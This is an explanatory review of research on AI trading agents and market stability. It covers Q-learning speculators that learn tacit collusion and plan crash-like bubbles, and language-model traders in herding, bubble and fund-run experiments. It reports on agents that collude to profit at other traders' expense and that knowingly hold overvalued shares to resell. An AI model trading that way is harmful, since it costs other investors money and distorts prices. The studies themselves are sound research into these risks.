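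Real price impact grows roughly with the square root of the amount sold, as the Tokyo data showed, so each additional sale moves the price less than the one before. As selling increases, the gain falls and the cascade dies out. Kohli found no tipping point in simulations with agents holding up to 15% of the market. Even with linear impact, risk rules applied to every client and agents holding 20% of the market, the estimated gain reached only 0.06, enough to enlarge a move by about 6%. Most of the damage in this model therefore comes from agents selling at the same time rather than from repeated rounds of feedback. However, the model uses daily steps, so it misses feedback loops that finish in seconds.

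Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, arrive at a larger effect. Their version of the gain, which they call the coupling, is:

coupling = φ × ρ × β ÷ λ′

They put the share of institutions that use AI, φ, at 0.70 and the correlation of their signals, ρ, at 0.60. The third term, β, which they estimate at 0.28, is how strongly a wrong price later changes the asset's true value. For example, a low share price can raise a company's borrowing costs, which harms its business. After including the price impact, λ′, they put the coupling between 0.15 and 0.35. The multiplier 1 ÷ (1 − coupling) is then between 1.18 and 1.54, so AI would make extreme losses 18% to 54% larger. If β is zero, the coupling is also zero, and similar signals make prices noisier without any amplification.

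These percentages are weakly supported. Meng and Chen assume a market like Kyle's, in which traders and market makers follow linear rules. They infer β from how long prices stay away from estimates of true value, but concede that such gaps also last when investors learn slowly. A more basic problem is that they divide by price impact, λ′, which implies that feedback gets stronger when orders move the price less. But selling can trigger more selling only if it moves the price. Kohli multiplies by price impact instead. Meng and Chen also describe a fall in λ′ as a thinning of the market, although by their own definition a lower price impact means a deeper market. Their claim that the danger accelerates as more institutions adopt AI depends on this step. Gains of 0.15 to 0.35 would produce the 18% to 54% range, but Meng and Chen give little reason to think that real markets have such gains.

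### Adding messages to the loop

What people and agents write can also create a feedback loop. The price rises, someone posts about it, readers buy, and the price rises again. The loop's gain is the number of posts per price move, times purchases per post, times price impact per purchase.

Suppose every 1% rise in an invented token prompts 40 enthusiastic posts, each post leads readers to buy 500 tokens, and every 10,000 tokens of net buying raise the price by 0.3%. The posts bring in purchases of 20,000 tokens, which raise the price by another 0.6%. Other traders may think the token overpriced and sell into the rise, which reduces the net buying:

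| Posts per 1% rise | Tokens sold by counter-traders per 1% rise | Gain | A first rise of 1% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0.6 | 2.5% |
| 40 | 10,000 | 0.3 | 1.4% |
| 80 | 10,000 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 80 | 0 | 1.2 | unlimited |

For the loop to amplify a move, posts must respond to prices, traders must act on the posts, and counter-trading must be too weak to absorb their orders. If any of these conditions fails, the loop stops. A flood of posts unrelated to the price can still push it up once, but the rise brings no further posts. Treating these responses as constant is a simplification. Readers who have already spent their money can't buy again, which lowers the gain, while a dramatic rise may attract new readers and increase it. Similarly, in Kohli's simulation, a client has a 10% chance of consulting their agent on a calm day and a 25% chance after a typical day's market move.

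Messages can also bring back the cascades that flexible prices weaken. Whether to forward a post is a yes-or-no decision, and there is no price that rises as more people forward it. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain in their 2021 survey that cascades can form when people pass on only a verdict, but not when they pass on their exact beliefs, because then each person's own information still changes what the next one hears. Agents that tell one another "buy" are therefore more prone to cascades than agents that report a 57% chance of a rise. An agent may also count the same information twice by treating a price rise as confirmation of the rumour that caused it.

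### What damps a loop

The traders who sell into a rise include arbitrageurs, who profit when a mispriced asset returns to its true value. AI agents can do this too. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in one asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. As language models replaced traders who placed orders at random, the price followed the true value more closely. When all the traders were language models, the average gap between price and true value was between about 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model, and it was smallest for the model that traded hardest against mispricing. Correlated agents therefore needn't destabilise a market if the signal they share is accurate.

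Unlike real traders, the agents saw a noisy reading of the true value. When Ross and colleagues also gave every agent comments claiming that this reading was 25% to 30% too high, the gap grew to between five and seven times its size in a market of purely random traders. The comments didn't react to prices, so the shared error widened the gap without any feedback through the comments.

Diverse strategies help dampen price moves because a move that makes one bot sell may make another buy. But the bots have to differ in whatever drives the selling. In Kohli's simulation, spreading clients over ten equal providers didn't change market-wide selling, while varying the settings of the risk rules reduced it.

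Similar traders can sometimes limit losses too. *Homogeneous AI Traders, Endogenous Liquidity, and Phase Reversals in Tail Risk* points out that they also share limits on borrowing and volatility, which can reduce everyone's risk when markets become turbulent. Whether this helps seems to depend on timing. Kohli replayed past crises with agents holding 10% of the market. The agents deepened the sudden fall of 2020 by 8.6 percentage points. In the slower 2008 crisis, they made the low point about 1.5 points shallower, because they sold early and had started buying back before the bottom.

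Kohli's model leaves out arbitrageurs, who might absorb the agents' sales or might sell ahead of them and make the fall worse. Arbitrageurs also have limited capital. In the token example with 80 posts per 1% rise, counter-traders hold the gain at 0.9, so an initial 1% rise should grow to 10% in total. If the counter-traders run out of tokens to sell when the price is up 5%, the gain jumps to 1.2 and the rise speeds up.

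## Simulated markets with traders that learn by trial and error

It is hard to work out mathematically whether programs that learn by trial and error would reach a collusive equilibrium, because each program keeps changing its behaviour while the others are learning to respond to it. Market data don't answer the question either, because researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms, as Goldstein points out in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*. Several groups have therefore built artificial markets, filled them with learning programs and observed what the programs end up doing.

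### How Q-learning works

A Q-learning program keeps its payoff estimates in a table, with a row for each situation and a column for each action. The estimates cover later profit as well as immediate profit. In most rounds the program takes the action with the highest estimate. In the rest it picks at random, which lets it discover whether another action is better, and it does this less often as time goes on. After each round it updates a single cell:

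new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate in the next situation)

The forgetting rate, α, sets how much weight the latest round gets, and ρ is the discount factor. Suppose α is 0.1, ρ is 0.95, the old estimate and the best estimate in the next situation are both 100, and the program has just earned 8:

latest evidence = 8 + 0.95 × 100 = 103

new estimate = 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 103 = 100.3

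This rule does not refer to rivals. If another trader's behaviour affects the program's profit, the program records only that some actions earn more in some situations.

The best-known evidence that such programs can collude is still Calvano and colleagues' study of pricing programs. Each program saw the previous round's prices, and nothing in the market was random. When the researchers forced one program to undercut its rival, the rival cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Traders in a financial market have a harder problem because they also face random orders and a market maker that adjusts its prices.

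### A market with two informed learners

Dou and colleagues replaced the informed speculators in their theoretical market with Q-learning programs. A new asset appears each round, much like an option about to expire, and pays out its true value at the end. Two speculators know that value in advance. They trade alongside noise traders, who ignore news, and a market maker that sets prices using data from the past 10,000 rounds.

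Before ordering, each speculator sees the current asset's value, the previous asset's value and the previous price, but never its rival's orders. It chooses among 15 order sizes and learns with a forgetting rate of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.95. Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times and continued each run until neither speculator had changed its strategy for a million rounds in a row, which took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds.

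They score profits on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is what a perfect cartel would earn. With very little noise, the learners averaged about 0.75, or profits about 10% above the competitive level. The percentage is small because even a perfect cartel of two would earn only about 12.5% more than two speculators who compete, as in the earlier example. In that example, a score of 0.75 corresponds to orders of 3.5 instead of 4, and a price 5 below the true value instead of 4.

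Prices also become less informative as a result. Dou and colleagues measure informativeness as the variance of informed orders divided by the variance of random orders, so cutting informed orders from 4 to 3.5 lowers it by 23%. In their simulations, higher scores went with less informative prices, larger mispricing and lower liquidity.

The speculators' profits come from different people depending on the noise:

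| Typical size of random orders | Each speculator | Investors who ignore news | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +54 | −108 | about 0 |
| 100 | +54 | −88 | −20 |
| 250 | +54.5 | +16 | −125 |

The market maker roughly breaks even in all three cases. The other traders would lose most of this money even without collusion, since the model's formulas imply that two competing speculators would earn about 49 each. Collusion increases the other traders' losses by about a tenth.

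The profit score is weaker evidence of collusion than it looks, because the 15 permitted orders run only from just below the cartel's order to just above the competitive one. In the earlier example, they would lie between 2.9 and 4.1. Two traders who picked from these orders at random would score about 0.68 without learning anything. To find out whether the programs collude, researchers have to interfere with them and see how they react.

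### Low noise: learning to punish

When noise is low, the programs learn a price-trigger strategy. Dou and colleagues explain how they get there:

1. At first both programs order at random. Large orders earn more on average against a rival that orders at random, so both programs come to rate large orders highly, whatever the previous price was.
2. As random choices become rarer, both programs keep placing large orders. The price moves a long way each round and profits fall to the competitive level. The estimates for large orders after a large price move fall with them.
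3. Occasionally both programs place small orders, and the price moves only modestly. A large order in the next round then leads back to large price moves and low profits. The estimate for large orders after a modest move therefore keeps falling, until it is below the estimate for small orders.
4. Both programs now place small orders after a modest move, which keeps the next move modest too. Profits rise, and so do the estimates for small orders. After a large move, large orders still have the highest estimate, so both programs return to them.

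Going back to large orders in step 4 works as a punishment, although each program has learned only which order earns the most after each kind of price move.

Dou and colleagues tested this by adding an unexpected random order after the learning had finished. When the extra order was 0.25% of a speculator's average order, the speculators did not react. At 2.5%, both traded more aggressively in the next round, and about as strongly as they did at 15%, as expected if a threshold triggers the reaction. This punishment lasted two rounds and was much weaker in the second.

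In another test, they forced one speculator to place a larger order for a single round. That speculator earned more and its rival earned less. In the next round, both traded aggressively and earned less than usual.

The most convincing test removed the previous price from the programs' inputs. The score then fell from about 0.75 to zero, even though the programs could still choose from the same 15 orders. Their restrained trading in the low-noise market therefore depended on reacting to past prices and did not result from the limited choice of orders.

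However, "low noise" is an extreme condition here. Under the model's formulas, a speculator typically orders 100 to 130 units, so random orders of 0.1 are about a thousandth of that. Price triggers remain the main mechanism only until random orders reach about 3 units, or 2% to 3% of one speculator's order. In Kyle's model, by contrast, the insider's orders are typically as large as all the random orders combined.

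### High noise: unlucky losses

When noise is high, the programs still earn more than competing traders would, but they don't punish each other. Dou and colleagues attribute this to what they call over-pruning, in which the programs abandon aggressive orders after unlucky losses and rarely try them again.

The update rule shows how this happens. Suppose a program rates a large order at 101 and a small one at 100, with α at 0.1 and ρ at 0.95 as before. The large order normally earns about 5 a round, but a burst of random trading can add or subtract 45:

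| Round | Profit from large order | New estimate | What the program does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky | +50 | 105.5 | Places the large order again |
| Unlucky | −40 | 96.5 | Switches to the small order |

After the lucky round, the program keeps placing the large order, and ordinary results bring the estimate back towards 101. After the unlucky round, the large order's estimate is below 100, so the program stops placing it. The estimate stays too low because the program updates it only when it happens to try the large order at random. This lasting underestimation affects large orders most because the same adverse price move costs more on a larger position. As a result, the programs behave as if they disliked risk, although nobody gave them that preference.

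When Dou and colleagues forced one speculator in the high-noise market to place a larger order, it gained at its rival's expense, as before. But the rival did not react, and the first speculator returned to its usual order in the next round. The discount factor, which sets how much weight the programs give to future profits, also had almost no effect on collusion, whereas in the low-noise market a higher discount factor led to more collusion. If the programs were limiting their orders to avoid future punishment, the discount factor should have mattered.

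The score depended heavily on the forgetting rate. A program with a high rate gives one bad round more weight. With random orders of 100 units, two programs with a rate of 0.001 scored about 0.2, while two with a rate of 0.1 scored about 0.8. At the standard rate of 0.01, the score was about 0.7, close to the 0.68 from picking orders at random, so a bias towards caution is hard to distinguish from a failure to learn much at that setting.

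Over-pruning also occurs at every noise level when few investors ignore the news. As in Kyle's market, the speculators then trade so cautiously that even a few random orders dominate the price. Dou and colleagues accept that over-pruning may not be collusion in Calvano and colleagues' sense, but argue that it harms the market in a similar way.

### Why collusion is weaker in between

As noise increases, the score falls and then rises. It is lowest when random orders are between about 3 and 20 units, because that is too much noise for price triggers to work but not enough to cause much over-pruning.

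The lower limit fits the test with unexpected orders. If an extra order equal to 2.5% of a speculator's own order is enough to set off a punishment, random orders of that size will set off punishments constantly. The programs then can't tell from a large price move whether anyone traded aggressively, and they stop learning different responses to large and modest moves.

The upper limit depends on how much luck affects profits. By the model's formulas, random orders of 3 units typically change a speculator's profit by 1% or 2%, which is too little to make a good order look very bad. Random orders of 20 units change it by about 10%. That is close to the gain from a larger order in the earlier example, where ordering 4 instead of 3 against a rival who orders 3.5 raises profit by 9%, from 16.5 to 18. When random orders are above about 20 units, one unlucky round can easily outweigh the evidence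 in favour of the larger order.

Adding traders weakens the low-noise form of collusion. Dou and colleagues tested markets with two to nine speculators and found that the score fell once there were four or more. Their results for the high-noise market are less clear. In the March 2025 version of the paper, they report that the score rises with the number of traders, although their theory predicts that it falls. In the July 2025 version, they say that fewer traders means more collusion under both mechanisms.

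### Learners that plan ahead

A basic Q-learning program reacts to its current situation. In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, Dou (2026) describes joint work with Goldstein and Ji on programs that also have a planning module, which predicts how an order placed now will affect later market conditions. These programs speculate in a market with positive-feedback traders, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs, who have limited capacity to correct mispricing.

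An invented example shows how speculators can profit from such a market. An asset is worth $100, and each unit of net buying raises its price by $1. Two speculators buy 5 units each, paying $105 on average and raising the price to $110. Positive-feedback traders respond by buying 8 units at an average of $114, which raises the price to $118. The speculators then sell all 10 units at an average of $113, earning $80 between them and lowering the price to $108. The positive-feedback traders respond to the fall by selling their 8 units at an average of $104, which loses them $80 and returns the price to $100.

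The speculators have to trust each other when the price peaks. If one sells its 5 units first, it gets an average of $115.50 and earns $52.50, while the other earns $27.50. Each therefore wants to sell first, and if both expect this, neither may be willing to start the scheme. Dou calls this time inconsistency, because a plan that suits everyone at the start stops suiting them once the bubble is large. Punishment is also weak, because a speculator who spoils the scheme early prevents a large bubble from forming, and the others have little means of penalising it without one.

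The simulated speculators nevertheless learned to do this without communicating. They used what Dou calls compounded price-trigger rules, which extend the simple trigger over a whole path of prices. In Goldstein's example, the asset's true value rises, and the speculators buy until the price is well above it, then sell until the price returns to it. Goldstein (2026) describes this reversal as crash-like. The speculators can also push a price too low and profit from the recovery. Basic Q-learning programs did not find the strategy.

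Speculators who collude by holding back leave the price too close to where it started, whereas those who collude by planning a bubble push it too far. The bubble strategy needs strong feedback trading. If the positive-feedback traders in the example bought 2 units instead of 8, the speculators would earn $20 instead of $80. If those traders noticed that they lost money every time, they might stop following the price, which would end the scheme.

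### Why other simulated markets give different results

Market makers have been the other main subject of this research, and their results depend heavily on what information the programs receive and what they are rewarded for. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2023) had Q-learning market makers quote prices to customers who might be better informed about the asset. The programs learned to protect themselves against informed customers, but they also charged more than the competitive price. The markup shrank as the number of market makers grew.

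These market makers had no record of earlier rounds in their tables, so they could not have learned a rule such as "quote low after a rival undercuts". The speculators who could no longer see the previous price had a similar limitation, but they competed fully in a low-noise market, while the market makers kept their markup. One likely reason is that a market maker's profit on a given quote varies a lot with whether the customer is informed, which makes its estimates less reliable.

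Foscari and colleagues analysed a market maker and a customer who trade with each other instead of competing for the same profit. Their collusion needs neither a threat of punishment nor a run of bad luck. But the model has no second market maker to offer the customer a better price, so it can't show whether the collusion would survive competition.

Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making*, found competition without collusion. They gave their market makers different goals and rewarded one for reducing its opponent's profit. It took business from a market maker that pursued only its own profit, and the average spread narrowed. A market maker with this goal has no reason to collude, because collusion would also benefit its opponent. Trading firms normally want to maximise their own profits, though, so the result is weak evidence about whether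 ordinary market makers would compete.

### Do the results apply to real markets?

People may behave differently in a laboratory than in a real market because they know they are in an experiment. Goldstein argues that this is unlikely with AI agents, because "they do not know the difference between the two", and considers the simulations quite credible as a guide to real markets.

A Q-learning program won't behave differently because someone is watching, but that removes only one of the ways an experiment can mislead. Its behavior will still change if the noise, the other traders or its own settings change. In the simulations, changing the noise alone replaces punishment with over-pruning. Dou and colleagues are more cautious in the March 2025 version of their paper, where they describe the study as qualitative and a proof of concept.

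Training time is a difficulty. If each round were one option expiring at the end of a trading day, 20 million rounds would take about 79,000 years. With a new asset every second, the fastest runs would take more than three years of trading and the slowest more than 8,000 years. Dou and colleagues agree that training in real time is impractical, but say that hedge funds often train such programs in simulated markets before using them.

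That makes the number of rounds less important, but the two programs in the experiments learned together, over millions of rounds against the same opponent. Rival firms would train their programs separately, and the resulting price triggers might not match. Pairing programs from different runs, with no further learning, would test this.

The simulated market is also more stable than a real one. The level of noise, the range of asset values and the number of speculators stay the same throughout a run. In a real market, volatility can double in a day, firms replace their models, and new traders arrive when they see a profit. The experiments with up to nine speculators don't test the effect of newcomers, because all the speculators start learning at the same time.

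Even in a stable market, price-trigger collusion depends on how the programs learn. Dou and colleagues tried 16 combinations of the forgetting rate and the speed at which random choices die out. In the low-noise market, five combinations gave scores of 0.6 or more, and the other eleven between 0.2 and 0.4. The high scores came when the two settings were in balance. Firms would presumably tune their programs for profit, which might lead them to such combinations, but they would be tuning against a simulated market rather than their actual rivals.

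The objection that the programs are too simple is less straightforward, because better programs could collude either more or less. Price-trigger collusion became stronger when the programs could see a longer history or past orders, and planning made bubbles possible. Over-pruning, however, is a learning error that a program would make less often if it forgot more slowly. A human researcher could also test whether larger orders are profitable.

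This also makes it important whether rivals use the same settings. With random orders of 100 units, a speculator's score depends on both forgetting rates:

| Own forgetting rate | Rival's rate is 0.1 | Rival's rate is 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

A firm earns more with the slower-forgetting program, whatever its rival uses. But if both firms switch to it, their scores fall from 0.8 to 0.2. The low-noise form of collusion is less sensitive to such differences. When a program with a rate of 0.1 was paired with one with a rate of 0.001, both still scored between 0.5 and 0.6.

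Dou and colleagues argue that firms might avoid this race to improve. They let the programs choose their forgetting rates by trial and error, and found that both could settle on high rates, which kept profits up for both. But at a trading firm, engineers would probably choose the rate. An engineer who tested the two programs against a rival's current one would see scores of 1.2 and 0.8, and would have good reason to switch.

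## Laboratory markets with language-model traders: herding and bubbles

Economists have long tested theories of herding and bubbles by paying volunteers to trade in small artificial markets. Many of these experiments are easy to repeat with language models because the volunteers read written instructions and typed their decisions. Researchers can give agents nearly the same instructions and compare their choices with the volunteers'. The agents in the experiments below exchange no messages, so they can affect one another only through trades and prices.

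### A herding experiment at the Federal Reserve

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances. Eight traders act one at a time. Each sees the price, the earlier trades and a private signal, which is white for good or blue for bad and is right 70% of the time. In every round, each trader states what they would do after a white signal and after a blue one. A trader who would buy in both cases is ignoring their own information.

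Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with eight copies of the same model, testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro separately.

The experiment has two main versions. In the first, the market maker moves the price by the full amount that each trade justifies, so traders always do best to follow their own signal. In the second, the market maker thinks there is probably no news about the asset and adjusts the price slowly, so copying earlier traders can be profitable. After two purchases, the price has risen only from 50 to about 58. A trader with a bad signal knows that there is news and that the first two traders probably had good signals. Under the model, this trader should value the asset at about 69 and therefore buy.

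| Decision | People, full adjustment | Agents, full adjustment | People, slow adjustment | Agents, slow adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows either signal | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Follows one signal, doesn't trade on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Makes the same trade on both | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Doesn't trade on either | 12% | 0.1% | 17% | 0% |
| Trades against both signals | 3% | 0% | under 1% | 0% |

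Hansen and Lee call the decisions in the first row rational, but in the slow version they weren't always the most profitable. Herding would have been more profitable in 37% of the agents' decisions, but the agents never herded. They also followed their signals more than 99% of the time in a third version, where the price stayed at 50 and cascades should form easily.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they avoided herding largely because they paid little attention to what other traders knew. In nearly two thirds of cases, they worked out the asset's value from their own signal alone, which gives 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. One agent faced a price of 15.52 and chose to buy even on a bad signal, because 30 is more than 15.52. But the price was low because earlier traders had sold, probably on bad signals of their own. Given that price, the asset was worth about 7 to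 a trader with another bad signal. In the first version, whenever agents made the same trade on both signals, they traded against the crowd.

### What made the agents herd

The agents did herd when Hansen and Lee told them in the prompt that herding was the profitable choice. In the slow version, they then herded in 47% of decisions, although herding was optimal in 82%, and their average expected earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Trading firms would presumably tune their agents for profit too, so the low rate of herding in the original experiment may not carry over to the agents they use. This tuning would be harder for firms than for the researchers, who knew from theory when herding would be profitable.

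The researchers also varied the colours of the signals. When the good signal was green and the bad one red, the agents behaved much as before. When the colours were swapped, Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded the wrong way in every decision, although the instructions explained what each colour meant. Llama 3 sometimes bought regardless of its signal. At a price of 99, one Llama agent justified buying on a bad signal by pointing to the rising price and the earlier purchases, which is herding. Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved similarly under both colour schemes.

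Hansen and Lee suggest that wider use of AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles. Their experiment can't test this very well, because each trader makes a single trade and is paid according to the asset's true value. Nobody can profit by buying an overpriced asset and reselling it for more, which is a common reason for joining a bubble.

### Two bubble experiments that seem to disagree

*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) describes a market where agents can resell the shares they buy. Each share pays an average dividend of 0.7 a period, while cash earns 5% interest. After 30 periods, the experimenters buy back every share for 14. Since 0.7 is 5% of 14, a share is worth 14 throughout, yet people often pay far more. In the 19 human markets that Henning and colleagues ran for comparison, the average price was typically about 21 above the share's value.

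Markets of 20 copies of one model stayed much closer to 14. The typical gap was less than 1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and about 5 for GPT-3.5, the worst of the six models. Grok-2 and Mistral Large produced small bubbles that burst, while prices in the Gemini 1.5 Pro market were below 14 before recovering. Henning and colleagues also ran three markets with four copies of each model. Two stayed near 14 and the third had a noticeable bubble. They conclude that language models are a poor substitute for human traders in experiments.

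del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, are more positive. Their agents, six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, don't trade. They forecast the next price for 50 rounds, and their average forecast helps to set it:

price = (20 ÷ 21) × (average forecast + 3) + a small random amount

If everyone forecasts 60, which is the equilibrium, the price is about 60. If everyone forecasts 70, the price is about 69.5. A shared overoptimistic forecast is therefore almost correct, and the forecasters, who earn more for smaller errors, lose almost nothing by sharing it.

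In the market where a higher average forecast raised the price, people in the original experiment followed trends and the price swung around 60. With GPT-3.5 the swings were large but slower, and with GPT-4 the price soon settled slightly above 60. Both models followed trends, GPT-4 about as strongly as people did. Like people, the agents mostly did not follow trends in the market where a higher average forecast lowered the price. In both markets, GPT-4's prices settled only when it could see its reasoning from at least the last three rounds.

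One of GPT-3.5's bubbles ended more or less by accident. In round 39, an agent wrote that it expected the price to keep rising but gave a forecast 2.5 lower than its previous one. This stopped the rise, and the other agents gradually turned pessimistic.

The two experiments' results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. In both, GPT-3.5 strayed far from the true value, newer models stayed closer, and the agents' strategies varied less than people's. But Henning and colleagues' human volunteers often pushed the price to more than twice the true value, whereas the people in the forecasting experiment moved it up and down around 60. The incentives also differed, because correctly forecasting a bubble earned people more in the forecasting experiment, while anyone still holding an overpriced share at the end of Henning and colleagues' experiment got only 14 for it.

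### Why the choice of model matters

In a larger forecasting experiment, the results depended heavily on which language model was used. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models with essentially the same price formula, again with six agents and 50 rounds. The agents had to forecast the next price before seeing the current one. The paper compares the results with an earlier experiment in which five out of six groups of people produced a bubble. It defines a bubble as a price above 300 for at least three rounds in a row.

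o3, o3-mini, Qwen3-14B and OLMo 3 7B Think formed a bubble in every run. Qwen3-32B did so in 40% of runs, and the other ten models never did. Three of those ten (GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash) forecast the true value of 60 or very close to it. The bubbles also differed from human ones. Qwen3-14B's took about 7 rounds to peak and about 9 to fall by half, while people's took about 16 rounds to peak and about 3 to fall by half.

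Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles come from models of middling ability, because weaker models don't project an accelerating price rise and the strongest ones work out the true value from the dividend and the interest rate. One result supports this: Qwen3-14B stopped forming bubbles when the researchers turned off its reasoning. But o3 was among the most capable models tested and formed a bubble every time, so ability can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also point to how aggressively a model forecasts.

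Results from markets with one model don't predict what happens when models mix. Saxena and colleagues put six different models in one market. Only two of the six formed bubbles in single-model markets, but 52% of the 50 mixed-model runs had a bubble. Some of these bubbles formed only after 25 calm rounds, so a short test could easily have missed them.

The researchers then tested how the steadier models react to the others by placing one among five copies of Qwen3-14B. Gemini 3 Flash began by forecasting 60, but when this failed it started predicting the other agents' forecasts. It earned an average of 536 a round, compared with 388 for the Qwen agents, and made the market more volatile. GPT-5 Mini also gave up on 60, but it changed more gradually, earned only 320 and dampened the swings. An agent that reasons well about other traders can therefore make a bubble worse while succeeding at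 its own task.

### Why the prompt matters too

*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) used almost the same share market as Henning and colleagues, but shortened it to 20 periods. Each market had either 20 copies of one model or 12 copies of each of two models. Ouyang and Sui tested 14 models and compared the results with published human findings instead of recruiting new volunteers.

DeepSeek V3 kept the price almost exactly at 14, while Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o Mini typically missed it by more than 10. Llama 3.3 70B, a later version of Llama 3.1 70B, missed by only about 0.2, so a model's family is a poor guide to how it will trade.

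More surprisingly, two models did much worse than they had in the earlier study:

| Model | Typical gap from 14, Henning and colleagues | Typical gap from 14, Ouyang and Sui |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 5.3 |

Ouyang and Sui even told their agents that the share was always worth exactly 14. The two studies differ in length and wording, and it isn't clear which difference matters. A single test of a model is weak evidence of how it will price the same asset under slightly different conditions.

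The agents in Ouyang and Sui's markets chased trends. For each extra 1% the price had risen in the latest period, they raised their forecast for the next ten periods by between 0.4% and 0.6%. They also acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors tend to. They joined bubbles even though they knew the share's true value. When the price was above 14, they more often wrote in their notes that the share was overvalued but worth holding until someone would pay more.

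Changing the prompt changed the size of the bubble. The average price appears to have been about 17 with the ordinary instructions. It rose to about 22 when the researchers encouraged every agent to ride the bubble and resell, and fell to about 15.4 when they discouraged this. Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require stabilising instructions in commercial trading agents. But the result also means that one badly worded prompt, used by many firms, could push a whole market in the wrong direction.

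In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) simulates a stock market with a full order book and prompts agents to act as value investors, momentum traders, market makers or other types. The agents stick to these roles even when they lose money. Lopez-Lira also warns that agents built on similar models might therefore respond to events in the same way and amplify instability. This warning is an inference from how closely the agents follow instructions, and the simulation has no human comparison.

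### A market where the agents barely traded

In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated a double auction that the economist Vernon Smith published in 1962. Eleven buyers each want one unit of a good and have a private maximum price between $0.75 and $3.25. Eleven sellers have private minimum prices in the same range. If the market works perfectly, six units sell at $2.00. The traders don't know this price in advance, but Smith's volunteers came close to it within five rounds.

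Struski and colleagues ran the auction ten times with each of three models. These are the results for the fifth round:

| Traders | Trades | Typical distance from $2.00 | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith) | 6 | 3.5% | not given |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | 11.7% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | 28.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | 15.6% | 67% |

The smallest model came closest to the human result. GPT-5.4 did badly because its agents improved their offers by one cent at a time and waited until the best bid and the best ask were almost equal. Each round ended after 300 turns, often before they had traded. A longer round might have produced more trades, but slow trading is a disadvantage in real markets too.

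Even Gode and Sunder's programs, which bid at random, did almost as well as people, though under different auction rules. Random errors can cancel out across traders, but if every trader tends to wait, nobody accepts an offer.

Average prices in the GPT-5.4 mini market were above the competitive level in every round, and agents often undercut one another by a single cent. Some researchers have treated this combination as a sign that language models are colluding. Struski and colleagues point out that this inference assumes agents would reach the competitive price if they weren't colluding, and in their experiments the agents often don't.

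### A run on a fund

Q-learning programs and language-model agents can respond to the same market in opposite ways. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compared them in a mutual fund game. Investors can redeem their shares now or wait until the fund's investments mature. Redemptions force the fund to sell assets at a loss, which the investors who stay bear.

Suppose a fund has 100 investors with $1 each, of whom 40 are free to redeem, and must sell $1.25 of assets for every $1 it pays out. Its remaining investments will grow by 10%. If nobody redeems, everyone ends up with $1.10. If all 40 redeem, the fund sells $50 of assets, and the other 60 investors share the remaining $50, which grows to about 92 cents each. Each investor who is free to redeem should therefore do what they expect the others to do, so both outcomes are equilibria. When the fund's investments are very weak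 or very strong, investors have only one sensible choice, and both kinds of program found it.

In between, the Q-learning investors all learned to redeem below a certain level of investment strength and stay invested above it. Copies of the language model formed different beliefs about what the others would do, so some redeemed and some stayed. Anand and colleagues take this as evidence that the models weren't simply repeating a textbook solution from their training data.

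The researchers then added a risk that the investment would fail completely, without changing its expected return. The language-model investors calculated the expected return and behaved as before. The Q-learning investors redeemed far too often after a few large losses, a mistake similar to the over-pruning in Dou and colleagues' trading simulations.

When Anand and colleagues gave investors noisy private signals of the investment's strength instead of its exact value, the language models began to coordinate. They formed a common belief about the other investors and redeemed when the strength was below roughly the level that theory predicts. Some Q-learning investors, however, kept redeeming when everyone would have been better off staying. The researchers compared both kinds of program with theory, not with human investors, so the experiment doesn't show whether either would make real runs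 more or less likely.

### How agents can herd less and still act alike

Hansen and Lee's agents rarely copied one another. In the study of 64 trading scenarios described earlier, Ross and colleagues found that different models' orders were substantially correlated. These findings are compatible because traders can act alike without responding to one another.

Suppose the asset in the herding experiment is worth 100, and eight agents each follow their own signal and ignore everyone else, so none of them herds. If the signals are independent, all eight trade in the same direction only about 6% of the time. If all eight receive the same signal from one data provider, they always trade in the same direction, and 30% of the time they all sell an asset they should have bought.

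Shared signals can also mislead the market maker. If all eight agents buy because of the same good signal, the asset is worth 70 on the evidence available, but a market maker who mistakes their purchases for eight independent signals would raise the price to 99.9. Hansen and Lee gave the agents separate signals, so their experiment could measure copying but not the effect of shared data. They suggest that AI could make traders' reactions to news more varied, but this depends on agents at different firms having different information.

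Agents with separate signals can also act alike because they process those signals the same way. With the colours swapped, every Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent traded the wrong way without copying anyone. In another round, with the original colours and a price of 30, all eight copies decided not to trade on a bad signal because they valued the asset at exactly 30. Making other traders' orders harder to see would not have prevented either mistake.

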